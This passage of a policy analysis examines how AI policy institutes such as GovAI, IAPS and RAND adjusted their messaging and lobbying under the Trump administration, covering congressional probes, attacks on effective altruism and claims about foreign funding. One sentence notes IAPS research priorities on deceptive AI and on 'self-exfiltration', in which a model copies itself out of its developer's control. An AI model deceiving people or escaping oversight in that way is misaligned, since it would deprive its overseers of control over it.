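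In a letter to the attorney general on November 21, 2024, Cruz argued that GovAI should register under the Foreign Agents Registration Act (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). That law covers people who do political work in the United States for a "foreign principal", such as a foreign government or organization. Cruz pointed out that GovAI had commented on federal AI policy, spoken at a Senate forum and met policymakers in Washington. It was also about to hold a conference in San Francisco with Britain's AI Safety Institute.

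The law defines political activity so broadly that most think tanks engage in it. It is harder to tell whether GovAI was acting for a foreign principal. Cruz cited its British leadership, its mostly foreign directors and its research collaborations with the British institute, but working with a government body doesn't show that the body directs or pays for the work. He also called GovAI's American branch a "shell subsidiary", although GovAI says the American charity is the parent and the British company is its subsidiary.

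GovAI told Reuters that it was "a strictly independent organisation" and would cooperate with the authorities if required, according to Business Day's *US senator Ted Cruz demands probe into European influence* (2024). GovAI has since expanded in Washington.

In a letter dated April 7, 2025, Cruz raised concerns about another nonprofit, the Future of Privacy Forum. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Investigates AI Nonprofit for Potential Misuse of Taxpayer Funds* objected to its federal grants and its work on an AI "safety" agenda under Biden. Accepting grants from one administration can therefore expose an organization to congressional scrutiny under the next.

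### Attacks on effective altruism

In November 2025, David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, blamed public distrust of AI on a $1 billion "Doomer Industrial Complex" funded by effective altruist billionaires, Fortune (2025) reported. Sacks cited Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who has mapped the think tanks and nonprofits that warn about AI. Such a map can show that the groups share funders, but not that they caused the distrust, since people may worry about their jobs or privacy without reading a think-tank report.

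The attacks intensified in September 2026. The Department of War posted "Americanism, not effective altruism", and Emil Michael, one of its senior officials, called the effective altruism movement's ideology "dangerous". *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) reports that about 70% of effective altruists surveyed in 2024 leaned left. That makes the charge of partisanship easier to believe, but the survey covered members of the movement, not the staff of policy institutes.

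### New language after January 2025

IAPS is one institute that adapted. In 2023, the team that became IAPS said it aimed to reduce catastrophic risks. In the executive summary of its March 2025 response to the White House, IAPS warned that America's leadership is "under threat" from China and named disruption of domestic markets and attacks by adversaries as dangers from more advanced AI.

GovAI took on subjects that mattered to the new administration. It studied how to promote American exports and how the Labor Department could measure AI's effects on jobs, a task it was given in the AI Action Plan. The Foundation for American Innovation, which favors light regulation, published the labor paper on its website. GovAI also ran its first fellowship in Washington in 2025 and relaunched its course on US AI policy.

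RAND hired the lobbying firm Mercury Public Affairs, whose team at first included Bryan Lanza, a senior adviser to Trump's 2024 campaign. The lobbying filings concern homeland security research, not AI. RAND runs a research center for the Department of Homeland Security, and the administration was canceling many federal contracts. RAND also published examples of its research saving the government money.

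The political data service Legis1 says the contract ended on May 1, 2026. Its cost figures are inconsistent. It reports about $538,000 in fees since November 2025, but the quarterly bills it lists start in spring 2025 and total $400,000. Legis1 found no policy result that it could attribute to the lobbying.

### Did the recommendations change?

GovAI is the better comparison because its researchers helped write a detailed proposal, *Frontier AI Regulation*, in July 2023. The table compares that paper with the work described in GovAI's report on 2025.

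| Subject | 2023 proposal | 2025 work |
|---|---|---|
| Safety standards | Develop standards for frontier developers | Outside reviews of whether companies follow their safety frameworks |
| Information | Require developers to register and report | A standard for reporting biological and chemical tests |
| Enforcement | Consider supervisors with legal powers, or licensing | Supervision of frontier developers; a flexible regulator for Britain |
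| Growth and trade | Not a main subject | Export promotion and the cost of data centers |

Most of the 2023 agenda remained. GovAI still published work that supported government oversight, which many of Trump's advisers disliked. But licensing does not appear in its summary of the year's research, and its US policy projects dealt mainly with exports, jobs and infrastructure. The comparison is imperfect because the 2023 paper had more than 20 authors from many organizations, while the 2025 work consists of separate papers.

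IAPS also kept some older ideas. Its 2025 response cites its own papers from April and May 2024 on checking chips' locations and on controlling consumer chips, so it didn't invent those proposals for Trump. The security and assurance section of the response's table of research priorities includes work on deceptive AI and on preventing "self-exfiltration", in which a model copies itself out of its developer's control. The summary doesn't mention these traditional AI safety concerns.

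### Adaptation or loss of candor?

A charitable reading is that the institutes started with the reason their readers cared about, as any good adviser would. This is reasonable when a measure has several honest justifications. Better protection for model weights, for example, makes it harder for China to steal a model and for a terrorist to get one.

The less charitable reading is that the institutes now hide what worries them most. This matters when the two justifications lead to different policies. The government might want American companies to move faster if the main danger is that China will get ahead, but moving faster could make things worse if the main danger is losing control of AI. An official who hears only about China can't weigh the two risks against each other.

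Most of the individual recommendations that can be traced back predate Trump's return, which fits adaptation better than a loss of candor. The worry about candor is more justified for priorities. One practical test is whether an institute still publishes conclusions that its audience dislikes. GovAI has done so in its work on supervision, and IAPS did so in 2025 when it asked for tighter controls on Nvidia's chips. Private briefings could be more or less candid than published work, but outsiders can't check them.

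### The June order and a divided Republican Party

The executive order of June 2, 2026 suggests that security arguments can succeed where safety arguments had failed. In it, the White House first refuses to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation", then asks companies to let the government test their most capable models before release. Cameron (2026), in *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*, calls this a fundamental shift from a hands-off approach. Think tanks can't claim much of the credit, though, because officials had started work on an order after Anthropic built Mythos, a model with unusual hacking skills.

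Republicans disagreed about how far to go. Kevin Hassett, Trump's chief economic adviser, suggested a system like the Food and Drug Administration's review of medicines. The White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, publicly criticized the idea. Kahn reports that Sacks feared a later administration would make voluntary testing compulsory. Yet 87% of Republican voters in a poll by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for such rules, wanted the government to be able to block models that threaten national security.

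A think tank can't win over all Republicans with a single message. A proposal for mandatory testing, for example, may please populists such as Steve Bannon but alarm the party's technology investors. Forlini reports a worry that attacks on effective altruism could disrupt the emerging agreement between the parties on AI rules.

### Claims about foreign money

Cruz's complaint about GovAI concerned Europe, but most of the accusations in 2026 concerned China and opposition to data centers. In June, Senator Tom Cotton asked the Justice Department to investigate an alleged influence campaign funded by Neville Roy Singham, an American businessman living in Shanghai, according to *Sen Tom Cotton urges DOJ to probe Chinese bid* (Nomani, 2026). In September, House Republicans Jason Smith and John Moolenaar urged the tax authorities to investigate China-linked nonprofits, according to *China ‘throwing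 gasoline on the fire’ in AI data centers race* (Nomani and Mizell, 2026).

The Bitcoin Policy Institute campaigns for more American computing infrastructure. Its *Foreign Influence in the Campaign against American AI* (2026) argues that this influence comes through three channels: Chinese and Russian state media, nonprofits that Singham funds, and foundations linked to foreign billionaires. The state-media channel is well documented because the outlets openly publish their criticism of American data centers.

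The evidence that foreign money drives the American opposition is much weaker. For example, the Wyss Foundation, founded by a Swiss billionaire, gave $1.255 million to the charitable arm of Americans for Financial Reform. That group later joined more than 230 others in signing a letter that called for a national halt to new data centers. The grant doesn't show that the foundation paid for the signature. The institute also finds it suspicious that legislators introduced a bill with similar demands 107 days after the letter, but advocacy groups often work openly with legislators on bills.

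Many people also have local reasons to object to data centers. In Virginia, which has the world's largest concentration of them, support for building more fell from 69% in 2023 to 35% in April 2026. The Bitcoin Policy Institute acknowledges public concerns about water and electricity. It also concedes that no organization in Singham's network has faced charges under the foreign-agents law or lost its tax exemption.

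The accusation doesn't fit the research institutes well. The Bitcoin Policy Institute mentions AI Now's guide to restricting data centers but describes this intellectual side of the campaign as domestic. Singham's network opposes chip export controls, while IAPS wants to tighten them. It is still fair to scrutinize foreign funding, but such funding isn't limited to AI's critics. The United Arab Emirates, for instance, paid CNAS for a private study in 2016.

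Broad suspicion could also discourage useful contact with China. The Bitcoin Policy Institute criticizes Senator Bernie Sanders for inviting two Chinese government advisers to an April 2026 panel on AI's dangers. CSET's researchers recommend talks with China about military AI, and an institute that arranged such talks might face the same criticism.

### A Democratic Congress

From January 2027, Democrats will decide what committees investigate and which witnesses they call. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) lists plans to examine Nvidia's compliance with export controls and the Commerce Department's conduct. Several Republicans also want answers from Nvidia, so research on chip smuggling should interest both parties.

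Other groups are already adjusting. Two days after the election, the technology-industry coalition Chamber of Progress called on the new Congress to set AI safety standards (Dille, 2026, *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards*). Rights-focused institutes may regain some of the access they lost in 2025. Groups close to Trump, such as the America First Policy Institute, will have to persuade committees that distrust his administration.

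Trump will still control the executive branch, so institutes that want to influence both law and enforcement will have to convince both parties at once. Tailoring the message to each party will be riskier, because each side can read what an institute told the other. Cruz based part of his case against GovAI on its website and annual report, and Democratic investigators could do the same with a document in which an institute promised to help Trump achieve "global AI dominance".
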